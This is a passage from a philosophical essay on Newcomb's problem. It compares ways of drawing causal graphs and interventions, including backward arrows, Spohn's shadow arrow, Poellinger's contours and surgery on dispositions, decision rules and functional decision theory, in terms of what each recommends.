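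Schmidt answers that in a deterministic universe any two events have a common cause, the state of the whole universe beforehand. If having a common cause meant that one event couldn't cause the other, nothing would ever cause anything. This is right, but the interventionist's test doesn't rely on the mere existence of a common cause. The state of the universe last year caused me to press a light switch and caused the lamp to come on, but the lamp would also have come on if something from outside had moved the switch. By contrast, if something from outside had moved the player's hand after the dwarfs wrote the cheque, the cheque would have stayed as it was. This fits what the dwarfs themselves say, since they advise anyone who asks before the prediction to leave the £1,000, and regard later advice as futile.

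The court case is also weaker than it looks. As Schmidt acknowledges, one could hold the player responsible for the death without saying that she caused it. The story does show that a very reliable link to the past need not involve strange physics, although Schmidt has not proved that such dwarfs are physically possible.

### Causation from the agent's standpoint

Schmidt's appeal to human purposes resembles a more general view of causation. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) proposes that Y depends causally on X if an expert advising an agent on whether to bring about X would treat X as evidence about Y. Fernandes defends a similar view in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, which explains causation by the kind of evidence that matters to someone choosing a means to an end. On this view, taking an umbrella causes someone to stay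 dry because her deciding to take it is the right kind of evidence that she will stay dry.

Price's argument starts from Lewis's view that our confidence in an outcome should normally match its known chance, with an exception for evidence from sources such as crystal balls. If a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails, it would be foolish to go on betting as though heads had a probability of one half. Now suppose that a fair coin is tossed at midnight, and the opaque box will contain the million only if the coin lands tails. The crystal ball shows tails for 99% of those who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. Given this evidence, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, just as in Newcomb's problem.

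Price thinks we could describe this case in two ways. We could say that the coin depends causally on the choice, in which case CDT recommends taking one box. Or we could keep our usual notion of causation and say that CDT, like Lewis's rule about chance, has exceptions. Price thinks these descriptions differ only in terminology, since the agent should take one box either way.

A two-boxer can object that an ordinary crystal ball shows what will happen whatever the agent does, whereas this one shows only what goes with each act. Price has a further case that makes this reply harder to defend. You may bet on heads, which pays $100 if you win, bet on tails, which pays $50, or decline to bet. Losing costs nothing. The crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when you bet, and half the time otherwise. Given that you bet, the expected value of heads is $1 and that of tails is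 $49.50. But Lewis's version of CDT doesn't allow you to use probabilities conditional on your betting, so the expected values it uses are $50 for heads and $25 for tails. If you can't decline, the crystal ball's information becomes unconditional, so Lewis's policy on crystal balls favours tails. It is hard to see why adding an option that nobody would want should reverse the recommendation. Lewis knew that such cases were difficult and said he had no firm views about them.

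Price denies that his account implies that smoking causes the gene. He says the correlation gives no evidence to an agent who is really deciding. If we assigned people at random to smoke or abstain, the abstainers would carry the gene as often as the smokers, and Price argues that a deliberating agent should treat her own choice as if it were assigned at random. While she is deciding, she can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could find out beforehand, because she could find it out and then act so as to break the correlation.

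Random assignment also separates versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is a seer who foresees even random assignments, people assigned to take one box will be rich, and Price counts the choice as a cause of the prediction. More realistic predictors would "fail dismally" at forecasting random choices, and Price recommends taking both boxes against them. So even on Price's account, the 99% record alone doesn't justify the arrow from the choice to the prediction. In both cases, Price's test gives the same result as the seized-hand test.

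The two tests seem to disagree about Schmidt's dwarfs. An ordinary coin toss would be as predictable to them as anything else, so people assigned by a coin toss to leave the £1,000 would still collect the million. Price warns that what looks random may have a hidden common cause, and here the earlier state of the particles is one. But Price also counts a correlation as causal if it holds between the act and something the agent could not, even in principle, know before deciding. The tiny cheque meets this condition, so Price's account appears to support the arrow from the choice to the prediction, while the interventionist's does not.

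### The charge of circularity

People usually use their causal beliefs to work out which acts will achieve their ends. If an agent's choice causes the prediction only when taking one box is an effective way to get the million, she must know whether to take one box before she can draw the causal graph. CDT would then be no help in exactly the cases where people disagree.

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, accept this consequence and try to turn it against two-boxers. They use an example of Dummett's, in which someone finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. He can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem, because staying silent saves tuppence whatever is in the envelope.

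A two-boxer might say that the word has no effect on the envelope because causes come before their effects. Price and Liu ask why that criterion should govern rational action in such a strange case. If the two-boxer's reason is instead that paying for the word would be irrational, they have assumed the answer to the question in dispute. Dummett called the link "quasi-causation" in 1954 and backward causation in 1964, but recommended acting on it both times.

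Price's account can avoid the circle because it defines causes by evidence rather than by effective strategies. It starts from conditional probabilities, which both sides can check by random assignment without first agreeing about causes. But a two-boxer will point out that this makes evidence the basis of rational choice, which is the principle that separates EDT from CDT. The two theories agree under Price's account because of how it defines causation, so their agreement is no new reason to take one box.

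Two-boxers still need to explain why causation, as they understand it, should guide action. One answer is that causal relations are those that still hold when people try to exploit them. This works well for smoking, since people who give up cigarettes to avoid the gene are no less likely to have it. It works less well when the predictor is good, because people who take one box to get the million usually do get it.

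### When the past and the laws fix the choice

Suppose the state of the world yesterday and the laws of nature together determine what the agent does. If she had chosen otherwise, the past or the laws would have been different. Since the predictor based the prediction on the past, one might think her choice makes a difference to it.

Most causal decision theorists follow Lewis in holding the past fixed. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* explains that we are to imagine history running as it actually did until shortly before the choice, when a small violation of the actual laws leads to a different choice. The prediction then stays the same. Some philosophers instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. But the differences might be too small to change the forecast of a predictor who relied on a brain scan. This point doesn't apply to the dwarfs, because they measure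 everything.

If this kind of dependence counted as causation, every choice would cause whatever had determined it, which is a good reason not to count it. But two-boxers can't use "the million would have been there anyway" as independent proof that the choice doesn't cause the prediction, because our causal beliefs seem to guide what we hold fixed when we judge what would have happened. Kment illustrates this with a lottery. Suppose you decline to buy ticket 17, and number 17 wins. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought it, since buying a ticket doesn't affect the draw. But if the company had used a different machine, 17 might well not have won, because the machine does affect the draw.

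Holding the past fixed also leads to trouble in a case devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Each act is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws determined that she would keep it down:

| | They determined that she keeps it down | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

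She can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT assigns the left-hand column the same probability c for both acts. Raising her arm then has an expected value of 11c − 1 dollars and keeping it down 11c − 10, so CDT favors raising it by $9. Yet she can be certain that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she keeps it down. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down, as EDT recommends.

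Kment still assumes that the agent can't causally influence the past, but asks her to evaluate each act supposing that the past and the laws allow it. If they allow her to raise her arm, and determinism is true, they didn't determine that she would keep it down, so she can only lose by raising it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether she thinks that facts outside her influence determine her choice. If she is certain that they do, Kment's rule gives the same values as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If she is certain that they don't, it gives the same values as CDT, which are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing if she considers the two predictions equally likely.

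When she is unsure, she takes a weighted average. Let d be her credence that her choice is predetermined. Suppose that she thinks either choice equally likely, and the predictor equally accurate, whether or not it is. One-boxing is possible in all the cases where nothing determines her choice, but in only half of those where something does. On the supposition that one-boxing is possible, her credence in predetermination is therefore

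(d/2) / (1 − d/2) = d / (2 − d)

The same holds for two-boxing. One-boxing is the better choice when this weight exceeds 1/980, the same threshold as for the backward arrow, so d must exceed 2/981, or about 0.2%. An agent who takes determinism at all seriously should then take one box.

Critics object that the rule is too sensitive to the difference between near-certainty and certainty. If the agent is sure that the past gave one of her choices a chance of 0.9999 without determining it, two-boxing is better by $1,000 under the rule. Once she becomes sure that the past determined it, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities also jump. If her choice is predetermined, supposing that she can take one box amounts to supposing that she does, which is strong evidence that the million is there. This explains the jump, but someone who finds it implausible could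 also conclude that the supposition is at fault.

Others have tried to change CDT less, or not at all. According to Kment, Joyce denies that the agent has a real choice if the past and the laws of nature determine her act. In a version of the bet where she isn't quite certain of determinism, Joyce would have her consider only the possibilities that leave both acts open, and so raise her arm. Kment doubts this, since the past might determine an act by determining that she really decides to perform it. Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson tell the agent to ignore any outcome that she is certain would violate the laws, given the act. Their rule handles Ahmed's bet, but Kment argues that it fails if we add a coin toss that makes winning and losing both possible under the laws, whichever act she chooses.

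Kment's rule can recommend one-boxing without an arrow from B to P. The agent still believes that her choice has no effect on the prediction.

### Control without causation

Some one-boxers say that an agent can control the past without causing it. In one example, two copies of a deterministic program receive identical inputs but are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Both display the same word on their screens. To get a particular word to appear on the distant screen, the first copy only has to display that word on its own. Doing so has no effect on the other machine, but the result is as reliable as any the copy could cause.

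Defenders of this view answer the objection that nobody can change the past by arguing that nobody can change the future either, if changing it means turning what will happen into something else. In a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, yet people still decide what to do and thereby control, in some sense, what happens next. The defenders see no reason why control in this sense should be limited to what a decision causes.

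Even if we accept this use of "control", it doesn't justify the backward arrow. Each copy controls the other in the same way, so a single arrow can't represent the relation, and drawing one in each direction would create a loop. Someone persuaded by the example has a reason to reject CDT but not to redraw its graph. She also needs to explain why some correlations give control and others don't, since hardly anyone thinks smokers control their genes.

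It may be a mistake to rely on clock order here. Scott Garrabrant's *Saving Time* asks whether that is the order relevant to decisions. A condition that Price takes from Dummett suggests an alternative: an agent can coherently believe that she affects a past event only if she can't find out about it before she decides. We could then order events so that whatever she can find out before deciding comes before her choice, and the hidden prediction comes after it.

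But she may be equally unable to find out how a coin landed yesterday, and her choice does not affect that. So an event need not depend on her choice just because it is hidden from her. If we replaced clock order with this order in a definition like Spohn's, the definition would no longer rule out an arrow from B to P. We would still need a reason to draw the arrow, and on the interventionist account there is none if the predictor only scanned her brain.

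## Arrows and links that do not stand for causation

An arrow from B to P might be defensible if it didn't mean that the choice causes the prediction. Spohn draws the arrow and concludes that causal decision theorists should take one box, but dismisses backward causation in Newcomb's problem as absurd. Spohn instead reads the arrow as the "shadow" of a common cause, the agent's own decision, which Spohn treats as a separate event from taking the boxes. Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but came to find it "self-pitying" to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality.

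### The toxin puzzle

The idea is easier to see in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's 1983 puzzle. One evening, a scientist offers an agent $10,000 to intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. At midnight a brain scanner checks whether she has the intention. If she does, the scientist pays her, whether or not she later drinks the toxin.

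By noon the scan is over, so drinking would only make her ill. She can foresee this the evening before, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to drink.

Spohn's answer depends on when she decides. If she leaves the decision until noon, it can't affect the scan, and she should decide not to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scan result and what she does at noon:

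scan ← decision → drinking

Suppose the illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000. An early decision to drink is then worth $9,000, and an early decision not to drink is worth nothing. She would do best, with the full $10,000, if she decided to drink and then didn't. Spohn replies that she can't plan this. Being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if she expects to reconsider at noon, she hasn't decided yet.

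This is the weakest point in Spohn's treatment of the puzzle. At noon, all the consequences of drinking count against it, so this agent has more to overcome than people who carry out yesterday's plans when they no longer feel like it. Defining "decided" to include a refusal to reconsider doesn't show that a rational agent can get into that state.

### How the shadow arrow arises

In Newcomb's problem, let D be the agent's decision and B, as before, the act. Spohn's full graph is

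D → B, D → P, B → M, P → M

This graph has the same shape as the common-cause graph, with D in place of the disposition C, and we can use the same numbers. All its arrows are ordinary causal arrows, and D comes before the prediction.

Spohn also wants a smaller graph for the agent to use while she deliberates, which leaves out the deliberation itself. The first step is to remove D by summing over its values:

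Pr(B, P) = Σ Pr(D) · Pr(B | D) · Pr(P | D)

B and P are still correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. In Spohn's general method for removing a common cause, this arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one, even if the earlier one doesn't cause the later one. For example, removing the gene (G) from S ← G → L leaves S → L, although smoking (S) is harmless in this case.

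The second step is to truncate the graph at B, as in ordinary surgery. Spohn's reason is that an agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to the acts she is choosing between, because she ranks them by how much she likes what she expects from each.

The prediction comes before the act, so the general method would draw the arrow from P to B, and truncation would delete it. Spohn therefore adds a special rule. When the removed variable is the agent's decision, the new arrows run from the act to the decision's other effects, whatever their order in time. The two ways of drawing the arrow give these results:

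| | Arrow follows time: P → B | Special rule: B → P |
|---|---|---|
| Factors before truncation | Pr(P) · Pr(B given P) | Pr(B) · Pr(P given B) |
| Factor that remains | Pr(P) | Pr(P given B) |
| Value of one-boxing | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Both products describe the same joint probabilities, so the special rule is entirely responsible for the change in the recommendation.

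### Whether the special rule assumes its conclusion

Spohn defends the rule by saying that the timing of a decision's side effects doesn't matter to the causal structure. Suppose an agent's decision to resign tomorrow makes her sleep badly both tonight and tomorrow night. If we leave the decision out of the graph and draw the arrows in order of time, one runs from tonight's bad sleep to the resignation, and another from the resignation to tomorrow's bad sleep. Truncation deletes only the first arrow. But the decision causes both bad nights in the same way, so it would be arbitrary to count one and ignore the other.

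This is a good argument for treating the two nights alike, but we could also do that by ignoring both. We ignore both if we perform surgery on the act first and remove the decision afterwards. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxing forecast then has a probability of 0.5 for either act, as in the common-cause graph. The answer therefore depends on the order of the two operations. The shadow arrow preserves the probabilities for an intervention on D, 0.99 and 0.01, so it misdescribes what would happen if something intervened on the act.

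Spohn's rule is reasonable if the agent is choosing D, with all its effects. But then the full graph already favours one-boxing with no backward arrow, and the rule only carries this result over to the smaller graph. Someone who thinks the agent is choosing B, with D already settled, has no reason to accept the rule. So the rule doesn't independently support one-boxing.

### Eells's earlier factor

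The philosopher Ellery Eells had already put the agent's decision into the graph in 1982, but with an earlier common cause behind it. If we let the disposition C play this part, Eells's graph is

C → D → B, C → P, B → M, P → M

Here the act and the prediction are correlated through the path B ← D ← C → P. Eells argued that an agent knows her own beliefs and desires, and therefore knows D. Knowing D blocks the path, so the act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. Two-boxing then has the higher conditional expected value, so even a follower of EDT should choose it.

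The same argument seems to work against Spohn, since knowing D also blocks the fork B ← D → P. If the agent knows that she has decided on one box, the probability that the forecast was one-boxing is 0.99 whatever she now does. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both $991,000.

Spohn's full model must include the agent's knowledge of her decision. But the smaller model, which ranks the acts, leaves out this knowledge and everything that follows from it. This seems fair, because an agent can't use the fact that she has decided on one box as a premise when working out what to decide.

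Even without the agent's self-knowledge, Eells's graph supports two-boxing. Removing D adds only an arrow from C to B, which truncation deletes. The prediction still depends on C alone, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Spohn and Eells disagree about whether the decision itself influences the prediction.

Whether the link to the prediction is causal is a factual question about how the predictor works. Sjölander draws an ordinary arrow from a related variable, the agent's decision theory, to the prediction and explains what would justify it. A predictor who knows only the agent's age, sex and education has information about things that may have shaped her thinking. One who also observes her eye movements, body language or neural activity may be detecting the thinking itself. If something from outside changed how she decides, this second predictor could adapt and remain accurate, but the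 first could not.

An agent could easily get this wrong by leaving out a variable. Suppose Eells's graph is correct, D comes before P, and the agent has never thought of C. Removing C by Spohn's general method leaves an arrow from D to P, as in Spohn's own graph. Her arrow from the decision to the prediction would then be there only because she left out C, and she would take one box for the sake of an effect that her decision doesn't have.

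### Deciding before hearing of the problem

The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. In that case, D can come before P only if she decided to take one box before she heard of the choice.

Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of the account. He suggests that the agent was committed all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals the commitment. He compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people have long held without ever asking themselves the question.

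The comparison shows that someone can have a settled answer to a question she has never considered, but it is less clear that she has therefore decided anything. A person who would refuse any bribe has a trait that explains her future refusals, but she hasn't yet refused a particular bribe. If D is a trait of this kind, Spohn's graph is the common-cause graph, which two-boxers already accept, with C renamed.

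It is also unclear what advice an agent could take from the argument. If deliberation only reveals which way she was committed, an agent who finds herself committed to two boxes can't change that earlier commitment. Spohn would probably say that a rational agent never finds herself committed to two boxes. But then the argument describes what rational agents are like, and gives irrational agents no way to get the million.

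### Three ways to connect smoking and cancer

Spohn insists that the result is still CDT, and uses three versions of the smoking case to show why. In the true story, smoking causes cancer, so people should abstain. The second is the smoking-gene case, with the desire to smoke as a separate variable:

cancer ← gene → desire → smoking

Here Spohn agrees with CDT's usual advice to smoke, and so does not accept evidential links in general as reasons for acting.

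In the third version, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by a route that has nothing to do with smoking:

cancer ← desire → smoking

Spohn advises against smoking, and even against wanting to smoke. Suppose people who want to smoke get cancer with probability 0.5 and people who don't want to get it with probability 0.1. As before, the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −20.

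| | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Has the desire and smokes | 1 − 20 × 0.5 = −9 |
| Has the desire and abstains | −20 × 0.5 = −10 |
| Lacks the desire and abstains | −20 × 0.1 = −2 |

If the agent can get rid of the desire, she should, and CDT implies this because the desire is a cause of the illness. But if she can't, smoking is better by 1, and abstaining does nothing for her health. Spohn's advice not to smoke therefore counts as CDT only if the desire is under her rational control. A decision is more plausibly under such control than a desire is, which helps Spohn in Newcomb's problem. But a two-boxer will say that an agent standing before the boxes is like someone who already has the desire, since her earlier state has already had any effect it will have.

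Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, also recommends taking one box but rejects Spohn's argument for doing so. In a dissertation, Poellinger objects that if the shadow arrow stands for a hidden common cause and this cause is again the decision, the decision contains a smaller graph with another shadow arrow, and so on without end. If the hidden cause is instead some past state whose link to the act nobody may cut, the agent only observes what her act indicates, which is evidential reasoning.

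The regress is avoidable, because Spohn gets the smaller graph by removing D, and the arrow in that graph stands for the D he removed. The objection that the agent is reasoning evidentially is stronger. In the smaller graph, B carries information about P only because it reveals D. When B follows D exactly, conditioning on B gives the same probabilities for the prediction as intervening on D, so we can't tell from the probabilities whether the agent is conditioning or intervening.

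### Hidden causes and feedback

Perhaps an arrow is the wrong way to represent the link between a decision and a prediction of it. Statisticians have other ways to join two variables, each with its own rule for interventions.

A bidirected edge, B ↔ P, is normally shorthand for a common cause of B and P that the graph leaves out. In Newcomb's problem, it lets us add the missing correlation to the bare graph, B → M ← P, without saying what the predictor detects. *On the Properties of MVR Chain Graphs* (2018) explains that to intervene on B, we delete every edge with an arrowhead at B, including bidirected ones. This removes B ↔ P, so CDT still recommends two-boxing, as it does when the graph shows the common cause.

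(In graphs that also contain undirected edges, treating a bidirected edge as a hidden variable can go wrong, as *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) shows by example. The graph considered here has none.)

In one causal interpretation, due to Steffen Lauritzen and Thomas Richardson, an undirected edge, B — P, represents two variables that keep adjusting to each other until their probabilities settle. The prices of two neighbouring shops might behave this way. In a simple model of the process, each variable in turn takes a new random value, with probabilities that depend on the other's current value.

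Lauritzen and Richardson also extended the intervention formula to graphs with such edges, as *On a hypergraph probabilistic graphical model* (2018) describes. If the council fixes one shop's price, the other shop keeps adjusting to it. Similarly, if an intervention fixes B, P keeps taking new values with probabilities Pr(P | B). The probability of a one-boxing forecast is then 0.99 under do(one-box) and 0.01 under do(two-box), which favours one-boxing.

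Nothing like this happens in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor makes a single, final forecast that the agent doesn't see before choosing. An undirected edge would also imply that anything influencing only the forecast, such as a fault in the predictor's instruments, was correlated with the agent's choice. With a bidirected edge or an arrow from B to P, the fault and the choice would be independent.

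### Poellinger's non-causal links

Poellinger proposes another undirected link, the "epistemic contour", for variables connected by something other than causation. For example, pushing a cart to the street corner also takes the hot dogs inside it there, but the cart's position and theirs aren't cause and effect. Poellinger also uses contours for conversions between units and for two names of the same event, such as lightning and an electrical discharge in the atmosphere.

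Formally, a contour is a one-to-one function between the values of two variables, together with its inverse. An intervention leaves the contour in place, so setting one linked variable sets the other to the corresponding value. It also deletes the causal arrows into both variables. To rule out loops, Poellinger requires that the graph have no cycles once the linked variables are merged into one node.

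For Newcomb's problem, Poellinger separates the prediction from the filling of the box. Writing F for what the predictor puts in the box, the graph is

D → B, B — P, P → F, F → M, B → M

where the link between B and P is a contour. Merging B and P gives a graph with no cycles, so the construction is allowed. Surgery on B deletes the arrow from D, but the contour carries the new value of B to P, and from there it reaches the money. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

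A one-to-one function allows no errors, so the contour can't represent the 99% predictor directly. We could instead suppose that the prediction is always right but that the predictor fills the box wrongly 1% of the time. This gives the usual expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

Poellinger says that the act determines the prediction "backwards through time" without causing it, and that the prediction is an image of the act. The graph is meant to capture how people organise what they know, and Poellinger concedes that it wouldn't hold up under examination as an account of the physics. The question is whether an agent can rely on the graph when she asks what her act would bring about.

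### Tampering with the prediction

We can test all these links by asking whether tampering with the forecast would change what the agents choose. The predictor writes each forecast on a card, and a clerk fills the opaque boxes according to the cards. Before the clerk reads them, an intruder replaces every card with one marked "one-box", without the agents' knowledge.

Changing the cards clearly wouldn't change what the agents choose. If 500 out of 1,000 agents were going to take both boxes, those 500 would still do so, and each would leave with $1,001,000. On Poellinger's graph, however, setting P also sets B, so changing the cards would make all 1,000 agents take one box.

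The probabilities below show how each link responds to interventions at either end, assuming the two choices are equally likely. The bottom row is for a perfect predictor. A link passes the tampering test only if its value in the last column is 0.5.

| Link between B and P | Pr(one-boxing forecast) under do(B = one-box) | Pr(one-boxing choice) under do(P = one-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, shown as C or as a bidirected edge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
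| Arrow from B to P, literal or shadow | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Undirected edge for feedback | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Poellinger's contour | 1 | 1 |

Any symmetric link that survives every intervention must fail, because it would let an intruder control the agent's choice through a card she has never seen. Suppose B and P still match 99% of the time when the intruder sets P by replacing the card. The agent then takes one box with probability 0.99 if the new card is marked "one-box", and with probability 0.01 if it is marked "two-box".

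Poellinger might reply that a forged card isn't a prediction. If P is an image of the act, the intruder has changed only F, which has no link back to B. The forgery then doesn't count against the graph, but P is no longer anything in the predictor's brain or on the predictor's card. It is the fact that the agent will take one box or two, which is just B. Merging P and B leaves an arrow from B to F, from the choice to the earlier filling of the box. Poellinger accepts that the choice causes the filling, so this arrow stands for literal backward causation.

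Links that survive every intervention are appropriate in other cases. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) discusses the levels of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and treats the total as their sum. Standard causal models can't include this equation, because they allow us to set all three variables at once to values that don't add up. The paper therefore adds constraints to the models and defines a new kind of intervention to go with them. Nobody can change the total without changing at least one part, so it is no objection to the constraint that tampering with the total changes a part. That objection does apply to a link between a forecast and a choice, because they are separate events and an intruder can change one without changing the other.

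*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) takes a more flexible approach and lists, for each constraint, the interventions under which it holds. In one example, a constraint linking price, supply and demand still holds when someone sets supply or demand, but not when someone sets the price. We could treat "the forecast matches the choice" in the same way. This constraint must lapse when someone sets P, or it fails the tampering test, and it must hold when someone sets B, or surgery on B will not favour one-boxing. Such a constraint behaves exactly like an arrow from B to P, so it fails when something unforeseen forces the agent's choice.

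### Entangled computations

A proposal from an online forum tries to get the benefit of a symmetric link by restricting it to agents that run the same computation. It treats an agent as a function a(b, d) from her beliefs b and a decision problem d to an act. Two agents are "entangled" over the problems d₁ and d₂ if

a₁(b, d₁) = a₂(b, d₂) for every possible set of beliefs b

Every agent is entangled with herself, and entanglement is symmetric and transitive, so it sorts the decisions in a graph into groups. The agent then follows CDT, except that she assumes every decision in her group will come out the same way as hers. If the predictor runs a copy of her program, the copy's output and her own choice belong to the same group, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

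The definition is strict because the two functions must agree for all beliefs. A predictor who uses brain scans and is right 99% of the time may not be running anything like the agent's program. The two would then not be entangled, and the agent would take both boxes. The proposal leaves uncertain entanglement to future work. It also doesn't explain how to find the relevant computations in the world and put them in the graph.

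One participant in the discussion suggests a broader version, in which the agent passes information about her decision along any correlation she has learned, in either direction. This would cover the 99% predictor but also make her abstain in the smoking-gene case. The original restriction avoids this because a gene doesn't compute the answer to her decision problem.

Entanglement can pass the tampering test if we apply the definition again after the tampering. Suppose an intruder flips the copy's output from "two-box" to "one-box". The altered copy no longer computes the same function as the agent, so it leaves her group and her choice stays the same. Likewise, if something seizes her hand and moves it, that movement isn't the output of her program, so the copy's output doesn't change. The link therefore breaks under outside interference at either end, as a correlation due to a common cause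 would. The link favours one-boxing only if deciding means settling what the shared program does, and not just what one body does.

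## Intervening on the disposition, the decision rule or the algorithm

If deciding means settling what a program does, the graph may not need a special link between the choice and the prediction. We can keep every arrow pointing forwards in time, as in the common-cause graph, and intervene on a node that influences both.

In *Decision theory*, the LessWrong post about Pearl's method, Anna Salamon describes three things an agent can set when evaluating her options: her act, her "innards" (the physical circuitry between her senses and her actions), or the output of the computation that this circuitry carries out. Intervening on the act removes its correlation with the prediction, but intervening further upstream can preserve it because the prediction is then one of the intervention's effects.

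### Surgery on the disposition

The disposition C has no parents in the common-cause graph, so surgery on it deletes no arrows. It drops the factor Pr(C) and leaves

Pr(B, P, M | do(C = c)) = Pr(B | c) · Pr(P | c) · Pr(M | B, P)

In the model used so far, the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.99 if C is set to one-boxing and 0.01 if C is set to two-boxing. The expected values are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

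The backward arrow gave the same figures, but only by implying that the boxes' contents would match the agent's choice even if someone seized her hand and forced it. Surgery on C has the much more believable implication that if something had changed the agent's disposition before the predictor examined her, the forecast would have changed too. Causal decision theorists can accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT would eagerly accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the prediction. She would turn down a binding commitment not to smoke in the smoking-gene case, because it wouldn't protect her from cancer.

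Surgery on C also differs from conditioning on B, although the two agree here. Suppose the predictor reads C perfectly and muscle twitches make the act depart from the disposition 1% of the time. A one-boxing disposition is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010, and a two-boxing disposition is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990. Conditioning on the act still gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, because someone who learns that she took one box has to allow that a twitch may have made her do it.

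Cutting at C has a problem with timing. The agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has examined her. Let C₁ be her disposition at the examination and C₂ her disposition when she chooses:

C₁ → C₂ → B, C₁ → P

Surgery on C₁ favours one-boxing. Surgery on C₂ deletes the arrow from C₁, leaves the forecast unchanged, and favours two-boxing by the usual $1,000. She is now deliberating with a brain in state C₂, so it isn't obvious why she should evaluate her options by setting C₁. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar observation about two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who can rewrite one program after the copying should make it defect, but someone writing the original before the copying should make it cooperate.

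There is also a limit on which causes the agent can usefully intervene on. An intervention on an upstream cause can guide her choice only if she settles that cause by deciding. In the smoking case, intervening on the gene gives an expected value of 0.8 − 20 × 0.5 = −9.2 for having it and 0.2 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.8 for lacking it. These figures are a reason to hope that she lacks the gene, but they don't help her decide whether to smoke, because her decision doesn't settle whether she has it.

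### Decision rules and mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues replace the loose term "disposition" with a more exact one, the agent's decision rule. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has one additional parent, called its mechanism, whose value fixes the variable's probability distribution given its ordinary parents. For example, the prediction's mechanism might be "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.99". The mechanism of a decision variable is the agent's decision rule.

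Writing R for the decision rule and Q for the prediction's mechanism, the graph for Newcomb's problem is

R → B, R → Q → P, B → M, P → M

The choice and the forecast are correlated because the predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's rule, so we can drop C from the graph. A rule assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing relevant before choosing, so the only deterministic rules are "one-box" and "two-box". Surgery on R gives the same expected payoffs as surgery on C: $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

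MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to classify decision theories by whether they evaluate the decision B or the rule R, and whether they do so by conditioning or by intervening. They also distinguish physical from logical interventions, because a causal model has to specify how one would measure and intervene on each variable. Suppose two machines compile the same source code. A physical intervention on one machine's rule would change the compiled program in that machine alone, while a logical intervention would change how the code compiles wherever it runs.

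This gives six theories. The table shows what each recommends in Newcomb's problem, with even odds on the rule, and in a prisoner's dilemma between two such machines.

| Operation | Theory | Value of one-boxing and two-boxing | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on B | EDT | $990,000 and $11,000 | Cooperate |
| Condition on R | Updateless EDT | $990,000 and $11,000 | Cooperate |
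| Intervene physically on B | CDT | $500,000 and $501,000 | Defect |
| Intervene physically on R | Updateless CDT | $990,000 and $11,000 | Defect |
| Intervene logically on B | Updateful functional decision theory | $990,000 and $11,000 | Cooperate |
| Intervene logically on R | Functional decision theory | $990,000 and $11,000 | Cooperate |

(An "updateless" theory ranks rules without first conditioning on what the agent has observed, which matters when the boxes are transparent.)

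Intervening on the rule instead of the act is therefore enough for one-boxing. But for a theory that uses interventions to recommend cooperating with a twin, the intervention on the rule must also be logical, because a physical change to one machine's rule has no effect on the other machine.

MacDermott and colleagues derive updateful functional decision theory's recommendation by reversing the arrow from R to B, on the grounds that choosing an act logically affects what one's rule is. The path from the choice to the forecast is then B → R → Q → P, which is the backward arrow with two intermediate steps. This path fails the seized-hand test for the same reason the backward arrow does, unless do(B) stands for something other than a change in what the agent's body does.

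### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first theory of this kind was timeless decision theory, in which the agent sets the output of an abstract computation. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares later developed, has the same central idea. An agent's decision function takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. According to FDT, she should ask which output would have the best results, and then produce it.

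Let F be the output of the function for an agent in her situation. The graph is

F → B, F → P, B → M, P → M

F is a parent of the act because her brain computes the function, and a parent of the prediction because the predictor's accurate model of her computes it too. The probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.99 if we intervene to set F to one-boxing and 0.01 if we set it to two-boxing, so the arithmetic is the same as for C.

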